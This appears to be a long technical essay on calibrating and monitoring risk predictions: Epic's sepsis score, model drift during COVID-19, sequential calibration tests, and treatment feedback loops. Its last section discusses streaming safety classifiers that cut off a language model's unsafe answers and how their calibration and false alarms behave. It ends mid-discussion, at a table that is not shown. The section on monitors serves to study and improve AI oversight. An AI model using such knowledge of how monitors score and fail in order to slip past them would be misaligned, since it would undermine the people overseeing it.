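The best-known sepsis score comes from Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds the medical records of about half the patients in the United States. In 2018 Epic released the first version, a logistic regression that gives a score from 0 to 100. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Singh attributes the difference to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

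Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at a threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Epic replied that this threshold was low and would produce more false positives, and cited a South Carolina study that linked the system to lower sepsis mortality.

The Michigan team also judged the score to be poorly calibrated. The size of the error depends on the prediction horizon. About 12% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, so a score of 6 or more, read as a percentage, could be roughly right for the whole stay. But clinicians who responded to every score above 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, a rate of about 0.9%. Over four hours, even a reading of 6% was more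 than six times too high.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study at the university, of 77,000 adults. The score ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when the researchers used readings from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only readings from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they used only readings from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that part of the score's apparent accuracy came from tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis.

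In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each had tuned it. It outperformed the original in all four, with an AUROC per visit of 0.82 to 0.92. It kept most of this advantage when they counted only readings from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

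Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement, but their main results allow a rough check. For each system, they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases and counted how often sepsis followed a reading at or above that score.

| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis later in the stay | Sepsis within 12 hours | Sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 3% | 2% |
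| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 24% | 5% | 2% |

As with the hypotension alarms, if the score were calibrated, each frequency would be at least as high as its threshold. Even over the whole stay, all four frequencies are below their thresholds, slightly in Michigan and Oregon and by more than half at Emory. Over the 12 or 4 hours in which a nurse might act, they are far below. Tuttle and colleagues note that the score is not an absolute probability, so this may not be a defect by Epic's standard. But a number between 0 and 100 next to the word "risk" is easy to read as a percentage, and the threshold that gives the same sensitivity is more than twice as high at Emory as in Michigan.

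These figures also leave out some of the sickest patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues dropped readings from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning, while no clinician saw its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, and 14.5% of patients who reached a score of 25 had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62 when they evaluated the scores hour by hour, and about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

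In this study, length of stay made the peak score look better than it was. Half of the patients without sepsis went home within five hours, so they had little time to reach a high reading. In Do and colleagues' data, by contrast, the patients without sepsis had the longer records. Tuttle and colleagues also took the septic patients' peak only from the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms.

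Tuttle and colleagues' hourly AUROC is also well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for single readings. Local tuning may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the average excludes any accuracy the model gains from risk being highest on arrival, which time since admission alone would show. When they added an eight-hour silence after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis silenced the alerts that would have come just before onset.

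Alerts that clinicians can see may also affect the labels. In surgery, an alarm can prompt a treatment that prevents the event, which makes a correct alarm look false. A sepsis alert can make a false alarm look correct, because it can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are two components of a Sepsis-3 label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the same sites had already used alerts from the old one.

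### When a swing is a fault and when it is news

Clinicians see a score move as well as its level. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, argue that scores which jump around without new evidence cost a monitor its users' trust. Their benchmark, CAREBench, measures this alongside accuracy on six tasks, including the onset of sepsis within 90 minutes in emergency patients. For a model f, let f(x_t) be its reading from the data up to time t. The stability score is

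L = average of |f(x_t) − f(x_t′)| / |t − t′|,

over all pairs of readings at most ten minutes apart, within a few hours of the prediction time. It measures how fast the reading changes, and lower is better. Keoliya and colleagues chose ten minutes with clinicians, as a period too short for abrupt swings in risk to be plausible. They also count flips, the number of times a reading crosses 50% in either direction.

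| Model, sepsis task | AUROC | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.0202 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.69 | 0.0494 |
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.0150 |
| GPT-2, forecasting step by step | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-32B, a language model with no training on the task | 0.62 | 0.1375 |

The language model's predicted probability changed by an average of about 14 percentage points an hour, compared with 2 for the random forest. On predicting low blood sugar, the language model scored 11.7 and every other model scored less than 0.03.

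The step-by-step GPT-2's predictions hardly changed over time, which is not clearly a virtue. A monitor that always shows the base rate for every patient has a perfect stability score of zero. The AUROC would identify that monitor as poor, but not one that gives each patient a sensible probability on arrival and never updates it. CAREBench measures accuracy at only one prediction time per patient, so it tests whether a model can tell patients apart, not whether it can tell a patient's good hours from the bad ones.

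The score also depends on how often the model produces a reading. A change of one percentage point counts as 0.06 if the readings are ten minutes apart and as 0.6 if they are one minute apart. Keoliya and colleagues found that scores were typically worse on datasets with more frequent measurements. The measure doesn't apply to a model that updates every hour, like the one tested in Berlin, because no two of its readings are within ten minutes of each other.

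Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for real changes in the patient, and they leave calibration to future work. Calibration could separate those changes from noise. Suppose a blood test comes back and the predicted risk jumps from 5% to 30% within a minute. CAREBench would penalise the jump whatever the test showed. Researchers could collect 200 such jumps and count how many were followed by sepsis within the horizon. If 60 were, the 30% reading was correct. If 10 were, the risk was still 5% and the jump was noise. If 30 were, the true risk was 15%, so the reading should have risen, but by less. The movement tests from the constructed example would not settle this directly, because the predicted event changes as the six-hour or 90-minute window slides forward.

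A jump in the estimated risk can also reflect something the doctor already suspects. The model from Do and colleagues receives flags that show which measurements are missing, so its estimate can change simply because someone ordered a test. If doctors order that test mostly when they suspect sepsis, the higher estimate may be accurate and will pass the check on the 200 jumps, but the doctor who ordered the test learns nothing from it. Researchers could find out how much of the movement in a model's estimates arises this way by repeating the check only on jumps that came before any order for a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics.

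## Hospital risk models when patients and practice change

Epic now lets each hospital tune its sepsis score on its own patients, but a model that is well calibrated when it goes live can still become miscalibrated later. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) attributes this drift to changes in patient populations, disease prevalence, measurement practices and clinical workflows.

### How probabilities fail while the ranking survives

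Suppose a model sorts 1,020 patients into three groups and correctly estimates each group's risk of death. Then a new drug halves every patient's odds of dying. The model's inputs stay the same, so its predictions don't change.

| Reading | Patients | Deaths before the drug | Deaths after the drug | Risk after the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 780 | 39 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 180 | 36 | 20 | 11.1% |
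| 50% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 33.3% |
| All | 1,020 | 105 | 60 | 5.9% |

The model predicts 105 deaths, but 60 occur. Every predicted risk is now too high, yet the AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.75. If doctors reserve a risky treatment for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, they will keep giving it to the 180 patients in the middle group, whose actual risk is now 11%.

A new mix of patients can do the opposite, changing the AUROC while leaving calibration intact. If the ward had admitted only patients from the middle group before the drug arrived, every reading would have been right, but the AUROC would have been 0.5 because everyone had the same reading. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring risk models for loans, notes that a change in the mix of cases can alter measures of discrimination. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would worry about this harmless change and miss the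 loss of calibration caused by the drug. A new mix damages calibration when the new patients differ in something the model's inputs don't capture, such as vaccination.

Recording habits matter because the model receives only what staff and machines record. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* covers 205 American hospitals. Some reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, but the records labelled both with the same unit. Without a correction, the same blood sample would give a model values ten times apart.

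### Two COVID-19 models that needed updating

The pandemic produced most of these changes within two years. Two teams replayed hospital records from the period in chronological order, updating a model with only the data that would have been available at the time.

Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, studied 3,514 admissions to six Dutch hospitals. They used a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with 18 inputs, such as breathing rate and oxygen supply. Once a day, starting eight hours after admission, it estimated the chance that the patient would go to intensive care or die unexpectedly within 24 hours. They trained one version on patients admitted before August 2020 and then left it unchanged. They updated the other every month for each hospital, refitting it on all the data so far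 from the other five hospitals and then recalibrating it with isotonic regression on that hospital's own data so far.

The updates hardly affected how well the model ranked patients by risk. The partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 33%, was 0.81 for the fixed model and 0.82 for the updated one. The calibration curves improved, however. The fixed model overestimated risks below 10% and underestimated those between 20% and 40%. Smit and colleagues suggest that dexamethasone, a steroid that came into use in July 2020 and improved survival, made the fixed model's estimates too high. They also point out that random forests have trouble giving probabilities near 0 and 1, so some of the error was probably there from the start.

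The updated model was still miscalibrated in some hospitals. Its overall calibration slope was 0.79, and its intercept ranged from −0.37 in one hospital to 0.49 in another, so the predicted odds were about 1.4 times too high in the first and 1.6 times too low in the second. Part of the reason is that 539 of the 541 positive outcomes were admissions to intensive care, which are decisions that depend on the doctor, the free beds and local policy. The model overestimated risk in one hospital that sent only 10.7% of its patients to intensive care, compared with 16% to 19% at four others.

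Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, worked with 34,912 patients from 12 New York hospitals. Their model is not a continuous monitor. It gives each patient one probability, at admission, of surviving the next 28 days. They tracked it with the integrated calibration index (ICI). To compute it, an analyst fits a smooth curve c(p) of observed frequency against stated probability and averages its distance from the diagonal over all n patients:

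ICI = (1/n) Σ |c(p_i) − p_i|.

The ICI is therefore an ECE with a smooth curve in place of bins.

Levy and colleagues trained the model on patients from the first weeks of the pandemic. On patients from the same weeks at a held-out hospital, its AUROC was 0.772 and its calibration error (ICI) was 0.047. On 25,677 later patients, the AUROC fell slightly to 0.758, but the ICI rose to 0.119. Survival had risen from 77% to 89%, and this 12-point rise is about the size of the ICI on the later patients. They then computed the ICI on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated this every 500 patients, and updated the model whenever the ICI exceeded 0.03.

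| Method | AUROC | ICI |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Shift all readings up or down | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Platt scaling | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| Refit the model with the same inputs | 0.749 | 0.014 |
| Refit and choose new inputs | 0.758 | 0.019 |

A single shift removed most of the error, as expected when the main change is that all patients' chances have improved. Levy and colleagues chose Platt scaling because it needs fewer patients than a refit. They picked the window and the 0.03 limit by testing values on records up to November 2021, which cover most of the test period, so the result is somewhat optimistic. But the gain is too large for that to explain, and two other types of model improved by about as much. Without updates, the model's net benefit was negative over a wide range of thresholds.

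Other models are updated less often. Levy and colleagues mention QRISK, which its developers update every year, and EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model first updated after twelve years. A short data window reflects changes quickly but contains few events, while a long one includes patients treated before care changed. At about 36 admissions a day, a hospital takes about eight weeks to admit 2,000 patients.

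### A good correction at home and a poor one elsewhere

*Variable-aware representation* tests how long a single recalibration lasts. Its model predicts once, 48 hours into an intensive care stay, whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers trained it on Boston patients from 2008 to 2016, with deaths and survivals balanced, and its raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19. Platt scaling on held-out Boston patients from the same years cut this to 0.010–0.015. The correction still worked on Boston patients from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, although mortality rose from 13.1% among the training patients to 15.1% in the last group.

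It worked less well on 54,696 stays in the other hospitals. The average prediction was nearly right, with an intercept of −0.08, but the slope was 0.72. At that slope, a patient whose predicted odds of death are ten times another's has true odds only about five times as high. A hospital that compared only total predicted deaths with total actual deaths would have seen almost nothing wrong. The records from the other hospitals date from 2014–2015, within the training years, so the error can't be due to the passage of time.

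Differences in recording may be part of the explanation. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, was recorded for 99% of Boston stays and 65% of the others, and lactate was recorded for 68% and 36%. The model ranked patients better when it had the coma score, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.775, though these patients may also have differed in other ways. A second model, built from decision trees on the same data, had a calibration slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.40 in the new hospitals. Its errors were of a different kind from the first model's, so a correction for one would not have fixed the other.

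Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, propose avoiding the calibration problem by using only the ranking of patients by risk. They predicted deaths from vital signs in five Australian hospitals, testing the model on each hospital after training it on the other four. The AUROC for death within 24 hours was 0.96, but the model generally overestimated the risk, by amounts that varied between hospitals. They suggest showing night-shift doctors a list of patients in order of risk, though the order alone doesn't show whether the next patient on the list needs a visit.

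### Testing calibration as outcomes arrive

A window with a fixed limit, like the one Levy and colleagues used, gives no guarantee about false alarms. Replacing the limit with a significance test doesn't help if staff repeat the test. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that checking calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. Even twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

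*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that is easy to run. It keeps four sums for each risk group (observed events, expected events, variance and number of patients), so each new patient updates only one group. In simulations with 2,000 patients, the test detected miscalibration 99% of the time when the model's calibration slope was 0.8. To follow drift, the paper suggests restarting the sums every month or quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

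A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart has no separate periods. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, compare each reading p with the probability q that would be right if calibration had failed in a particular way:

q = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

This is the curve of Platt scaling, with δ multiplying the odds and γ stretching the readings. Each outcome adds a score W to the chart, equal to ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The running total can't fall below zero:

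S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

For the patients with a reading of 20% in the table above, setting δ = 1/2 and γ = 1 tests for halved odds and gives q = 1/9. Each survivor adds 0.105 to the score and each death subtracts 0.588. If 20% is right, the score falls by an average of 0.033 per patient and the total keeps returning to zero. After the new drug, the score rises by an average of 0.028 per patient.

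The chart signals when the total passes a limit, which Franck and colleagues set by simulating outcomes from the readings. In their simulations, a calibrated model had a 0.5% chance of a false signal at each step, or about one every 200 steps. When the odds were halved, the chart signalled after 38 steps on average. A higher limit reduces false signals but delays real ones, and any chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false signal.

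A test built on e-values can limit the chance of ever making that mistake. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated. For the 20% readings, the e-value can be q/p = 5/9 for each death and (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 10/9 for each survivor, because 0.2 × 5/9 + 0.8 × 10/9 = 1. The test works like a bet against the model that starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 5/9 for every death and 10/9 for every survivor, and has no expected profit if the model is calibrated. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. The same reasoning limits how often a calibrated forecast can climb from 5% to 50%.

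Suppose 12 of the first 108 patients die, which is one in nine. The money is then (10/9)^96 × (5/9)^12 = 21, so staff can conclude that the model is wrong. If 22 had died, about as many as the model predicts, it would be 0.02. A single test planned in advance would have needed only 63 patients, with seven deaths, to reject the model at the 5% level, so being able to check the result after every patient takes 45 more patients.

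One weakness of this bet is that it can't detect a rise in risk, since extra deaths only lose money. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is also an e-value, so staff can split the money between a bet on halved odds and a bet on doubled odds. The winning bet then has to reach 40 instead of 20, which takes about 24 more patients.

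The second weakness is that a long history of good calibration delays detection. After 1,000 patients for whom 20% was right, the money has typically shrunk to about e^−33, and once the drug arrives it takes roughly 1,280 patients to reach 20. Farran's solution is to start a new bet at every step, with a share of the money that shrinks over time. A bet that starts at patient 1,000 has about a millionth of the money and must grow 20-million-fold, which takes about 590 patients. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 would need only about 100 because its statistic never falls below zero, but it would give a false alarm every several hundred patients.

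Farran's monitor detects only changes in calibration, so it doesn't flag a model that has always been wrong in the same way. *Which Loans, Not How Many* describes a narrower test that monitors only the calibration slope and doesn't respond to changes in the overall event rate. A hospital that already shifts its readings up or down every month could use such a test to detect when shifting them is no longer enough. Before replacing a model, it could compare the old and new models' forecasts of the same events using the e-values from Henzi and Ziegel's *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021).

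### Outcomes that arrive late

Levy and colleagues could not know a patient's outcome until 28 days after admission, so each update reached new patients only after that delay. When they ran the simulation as if outcomes were known at once, the results were too optimistic. The delay can matter more than the choice of test. At 36 admissions a day, the 108 patients in the example would arrive in three days, but staff would have to wait another four weeks for all their outcomes.

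Staff also can't check calibration by counting outcomes as they come in. A death is known the day it happens, but survival is known only on day 28. The first outcomes are therefore all deaths, and even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to underestimate the risk.

Overlapping forecasts cause a further problem. With hourly sepsis readings and a six-hour horizon, one onset determines the outcome of six readings in a row. The e-values of neighbouring readings therefore can't be multiplied as if each were new evidence, because their product can grow large by chance more often than the 1-in-20 limit allows. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple product fails for any forecast that looks more than one step ahead. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes a fix, which for the sepsis monitor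 means splitting the readings into six sequences, each with one reading every six hours, then multiplying the e-values within each sequence and averaging the six products. The sequences contain much the same information, so the test needs up to six times as many readings. Even then, a patient whose risk is higher than the model's inputs reveal stays that way from one reading to the next, so it is safer to use one reading per patient.

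### When a warning prevents the event

All these tests compare readings with outcomes, but a useful warning changes the outcome. As with the hypotension alarms, a correct warning looks false afterwards if it leads to successful treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model with this problem as a victim of its own success.

Refitting a risk model can make outcomes worse. Suppose that each month 100 patients have a 40% risk of an event without treatment, and the model correctly shows 40%. Staff treat everyone above 30%, and treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients have the event. If the hospital refits the model on that month's data, the model will show 20% for such patients, staff will stop treating them, and 40 will have the event. The next refit will bring the reading back to 40%. With monthly refits, the hospital averages 30 events a month, compared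 with 20 if it leaves the model alone. Franck and colleagues suggest that after a signal, asking experts in the field what has changed is probably better than simply recalibrating on recent data.

One solution is to define the reading as the risk under usual care and check it only on patients who got usual care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this is valid. The simplest case is when, among patients with the same reading, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. This condition often fails. Suppose nurses treat the 50 of the 100 patients who look worst, whose risk without treatment is 55%, and don't treat the other 50, whose risk is 25%. About 25% of the untreated patients then have events, so a correct reading of 40% looks much too high.

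Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still work in this situation if the bias stays constant, because the 15-point gap is then part of the baseline and a further change still shows up. But the gap will change if nurses come to trust the model more or less.

Staff trust in a model can also hide drift directly. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model had become inaccurate mainly for the patients at highest risk. Detection took much longer because almost none of those patients remained untreated. They mention withholding the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients, when that is ethical, as a possible remedy.

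They also found that updating a model can interfere with monitoring it. When they simulated a large change, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a small change, retraining often repaired the model before any alarm, and fewer than half the runs produced an alarm. On real records, a fixed model of nausea risk after surgery set off an alarm during the pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed calibrated. They warn that staff must use different patients for updating and for monitoring.

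*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks such situations by difficulty. In the easiest, a new treatment arrives with the model, so nobody received it before. In the hardest, new guidelines or other software also change care for patients who never had an alert.

### Good calibration as a sign that nothing changed

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that if a model is calibrated on past patients and remains calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, its use has not changed outcomes.

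The proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient, where doctors used to treat everybody or nobody and now treat only patients whose reading is above a threshold. The model must give the two kinds different readings, or the threshold could not separate them. If the model is calibrated both on past data and after launch, the reading for each kind equals its event rate in both periods. Each kind's event rate is therefore unchanged, so either its treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect on that rate.

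The result is weaker outside that case. Real models give the same reading to many different patients, so harm to some can cancel benefit to others. The effects of a successful treatment and the arrival of sicker patients can also cancel. The theorem also concerns treatment decisions made with a fixed model. Hospitals used the model from Levy and colleagues partly for planning beds and staff, where a prediction can help without altering anyone's survival. Once a hospital recalibrates on recent outcomes, the reading becomes the risk given the care patients now receive, which is the right number for planning beds but not for deciding whether to withdraw that care.

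The AUROC isn't a safe guide after launch either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model gives a good chance of surviving six months. These patients have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most. Those patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUROC rises. A falling AUROC can mean that the model helped patients or harmed them. If doctors treated nobody before and now give high-risk patients a drug that works, the AUROC falls because those patients do better. If doctors treated everybody before and now withhold the drug from low-risk patients, the AUROC falls because those patients do worse.

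For these reasons, van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is not enough, since other things change at the same time. They prefer a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also suggest building models that estimate a patient's risk both with and without treatment. Such a model would have predicted a low event rate among treated patients, but checking its estimates of untreated risk would still require untreated patients.

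## Classifiers that score a language model's text as it is written

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and many services show each token to the user as soon as it appears. A classifier that reads only finished answers can't stop a harmful one before the user has seen it. A streaming safeguard scores the unfinished text instead. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, define its output at token t as

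c_t = P(r = 1 | X, y_1, …, y_t),

where X is the user's prompt, y_1 to y_t are the tokens so far, and r = 1 means "unsafe". If c_t passes a threshold, the program cuts the answer off.

Stopping an answer hides how it would have ended, just as treating a patient hides whether the predicted event would have happened without treatment. But developers can let the model finish a copy of the answer that no user will read, and can do so many times from the same opening, which hospitals cannot do with patients.

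### Harmful so far, or harmful in the end

The definition doesn't settle whether "unsafe" refers to the text so far or to the finished answer. Suppose an answer begins "There are three steps, and the first is", and six in ten continuations would turn out harmful. A monitor of the text so far should read close to zero, because nothing harmful has been written yet. A monitor that predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful should read 60%.

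The two questions need different labels. Labelling text as "harmful so far" requires finding the point where the harm begins. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels every opening that stops before the first unsafe sentence as safe and longer ones as unsafe. Labelling single tokens is harder, since a word's harmfulness usually depends on the words around it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier dataset that marked all the content words in harmful sentences as harmful. SingProbe instead labels each answer up to the end of its first sentence, its second, and so on.

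When a classifier predicts whether an answer will end up harmful, a label on the finished answer is enough to test the prediction, but it gives only one yes or no for each opening. Labeling several continuations of the same opening shows how often that opening leads to a harmful answer.

Whether an answer will end harmful is one fixed event, so its correct probability should be a martingale, meaning that it never changes in a predictable direction. The correct probability that the text is harmful so far can be expected to rise but never to fall, because harm already in the text stays there. It also can't exceed the probability that the answer will end harmful, and the two are equal at the last token.

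Researchers can misread a result if they confuse detecting harm already in the text with predicting harm later in the answer. Fang and colleagues had annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 answers, then recorded where each safeguard stopped each answer. Two safeguards trained on token labels tended to stop well before the marked point, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to keywords. But they chose answers in which the harmful passage was easy to locate, so a safeguard that predicted how these answers would end was right to stop early. Only tests on harmless answers with similar openings could show whether the safeguards were predicting the harm or reacting to keywords.

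### A correction that depends on length

Because a text classifier's calibration error can change as more of the text arrives, Leathart and Polaczuk proposed a method called temporal calibration in 2020. If the sequence has a fixed number of steps, they fit a separate correction π_t at each one, using held-out sequences cut off at that step:

q_t = π_t(z_t; θ_t),

where z_t is the model's logit and θ_t are the parameters that minimise log loss at step t. For texts of any length, they let the temperature vary smoothly:

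q_t = σ(g(t) × z_t), with g(t) = γ − α e^(−βt − s).

Here t is the text's length so far divided by the length of the longest text in the held-out set, and g(t) is one divided by the temperature. For example, with γ = 1, α = 0.8, β = 5 and s = 0, a raw reading of 90% becomes 61% at t = 0, 82% at t = 0.2 and 90% at t = 1.

They tested the smooth version on film reviews, cutting each one at five random points and asking whether the review was positive.

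| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature | ECE, temperature varies with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging network | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Recurrent network | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| BERT, an early transformer | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.085 |

The averaging network gained most. It averages the numerical codes of the words so far and has no information about how many there were, so it was overconfident on short texts. A single temperature usually fitted one range of lengths well, and the error rose on either side. It still cut the averaging network's log loss from 0.646 to 0.548, and a temperature that varied with length cut it to 0.497. The ECE figures are averages of ten runs that differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.077 for the uncorrected network. On a larger set of food reviews, the gains for the other two models were small, and a single temperature was slightly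 better than a varying one for BERT.

Progress can be measured by something other than length. For a video game played in rounds, Leathart and Polaczuk fitted a separate temperature for each round, which lowered the ECE from 0.032 to 0.024. Fitting a separate temperature for each difference in score raised it to 0.045, perhaps because a two-round lead means something different in round two than near the end.

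These experiments are mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and none of the texts were harmful. Harmful answers are rare, so a safeguard trained on balanced data would need a shift in its scores as well as a temperature that varies with time. Leathart and Polaczuk say that other corrections could also vary with time, and Platt scaling would supply the shift. Fitting it requires enough harmful answers at every length, and five truncated versions of one answer provide much less information than five separate answers.

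Later researchers have used related ideas mostly outside text. *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* (2025) passes the forecast's lead time to a small network that sets a scaling temperature for each point on a rain map. *VLAConf* (2026), which estimates whether a robot will complete its task, includes the step number in its score, takes the mean or maximum of the scores so far and applies a single Platt curve. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured the calibration of robot controllers over the course of a task and found that calibration error rose near the end.

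*Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) tested how much calibration matters to programs that decide when they have seen enough of a series to classify it. Without calibration, a method that predicts future costs did much worse, while one that compares its confidence with a fixed threshold did only slightly worse.

### Estimating how the answer will end

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, chose the "will end harmful" target and trained a safeguard on it directly. They built the training labels in three steps:

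1. Let a language model write the first k tokens of an answer, with k between 5 and 15.
2. From that point, let it continue 16 times, for up to 512 tokens each.
3. Have a second classifier judge each finished answer, and use the share it calls unsafe as the label.

If 4 of the 16 answers are unsafe, the label is 25%. The safeguard then learns to predict the label by minimising log loss.

ProbGuard is also unusual in using the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens before it picks one. At each step, ProbGuard takes the 50 most likely candidates, converts them to its own vocabulary and averages their codes, weighted by probability. It therefore receives information about likely alternatives as well as the text the model wrote. It needs no access to the model's internal activations, so it can work with models of different designs.

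Huang and colleagues compared it with 13 other methods on three language models and three sets of safety prompts. After ten tokens, its ECE averaged 0.037 over the nine combinations, against 0.131 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the best alternative. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine and the lowest ECE in eight. Its ECE fell as the text grew, from 0.023 at five tokens to 0.014 at twenty, without a separate correction for each length.

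Part of its lead comes from the choice of target, which is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the first ten tokens are harmless but 60% of their continuations are harmful, a safeguard that correctly gives the text so far a probability near zero scores badly. The comparison shows that such safeguards are poor at predicting how an answer will end, but it doesn't show that they are poorly calibrated for the text so far.

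Huang and colleagues' Brier scores are not directly comparable with ordinary ones, because they compare each prediction with the share of unsafe continuations instead of with a single yes or no. If the true chance is 50%, a perfect prediction scores close to zero on their version and 0.25 on the usual one. With only 16 continuations, the share has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true chance is 50%. In one setting, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014, and the researchers' test of the labels suggests that sampling noise accounts for more than a third of that.

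The test doesn't show whether the safeguard is calibrated on ordinary traffic, because all the prompts came from safety datasets. On one of those datasets, the judge wrongly labeled 5.8% of safe answers unsafe. If it made the same errors on everyday requests, a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would get labels averaging 6.7%. A safeguard that matched those labels perfectly would give probabilities averaging nearly seven times the true rate. The test also covers only the first twenty tokens, or about one sentence.

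### How small error rates add up

Suppose a safeguard gives a false high score at one harmless token in 1,000, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one in a harmless answer of n tokens is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, its errors are independent, and a single flag stops the answer, it will stop about 15% of harmless 160-token answers and 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers. To stop only 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers, it would have to wrongly flag only about one token in 100,000.

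A reliability diagram can miss this problem. Take 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, ten of which turn harmful halfway through, and suppose the safeguard gives a high score to every token after that point. Those answers contribute 5,000 correct high scores, and the harmless text contributes about 995 false ones. About 83% of the high scores are therefore correct (5,000/5,995), so if every high score is 83%, the safeguard is calibrated over all tokens. But it stops 626 of the 990 harmless answers, and only 1.6% of the answers it stops are harmful.

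If a safeguard gave the correct probability based on the whole text so far, at most 1.2% of answers would ever reach 83%, however long they were. This follows from the limit on climbing forecasts in the constructed example, because one answer in 100 here ends up harmful and 0.01/0.83 is 1.2%. The limit applies to both targets, because the probability of harm so far is never higher than the probability of harm in the end. The safeguard here exceeds the limit because it gives the same 83% to an isolated high score, which is almost always wrong, and to the tenth high score in a row, which is almost certainly right.

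Requiring several high scores in a row separates the two cases. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the simplest version, which flags an answer only when a token and the one before it both score as unsafe or controversial. How much this helps depends on whether errors come singly or in clusters. The table gives the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that each rule stops. In the last column, one token in 1,000 still gets a false high score, but the token after it then has a 30% chance of getting one too.

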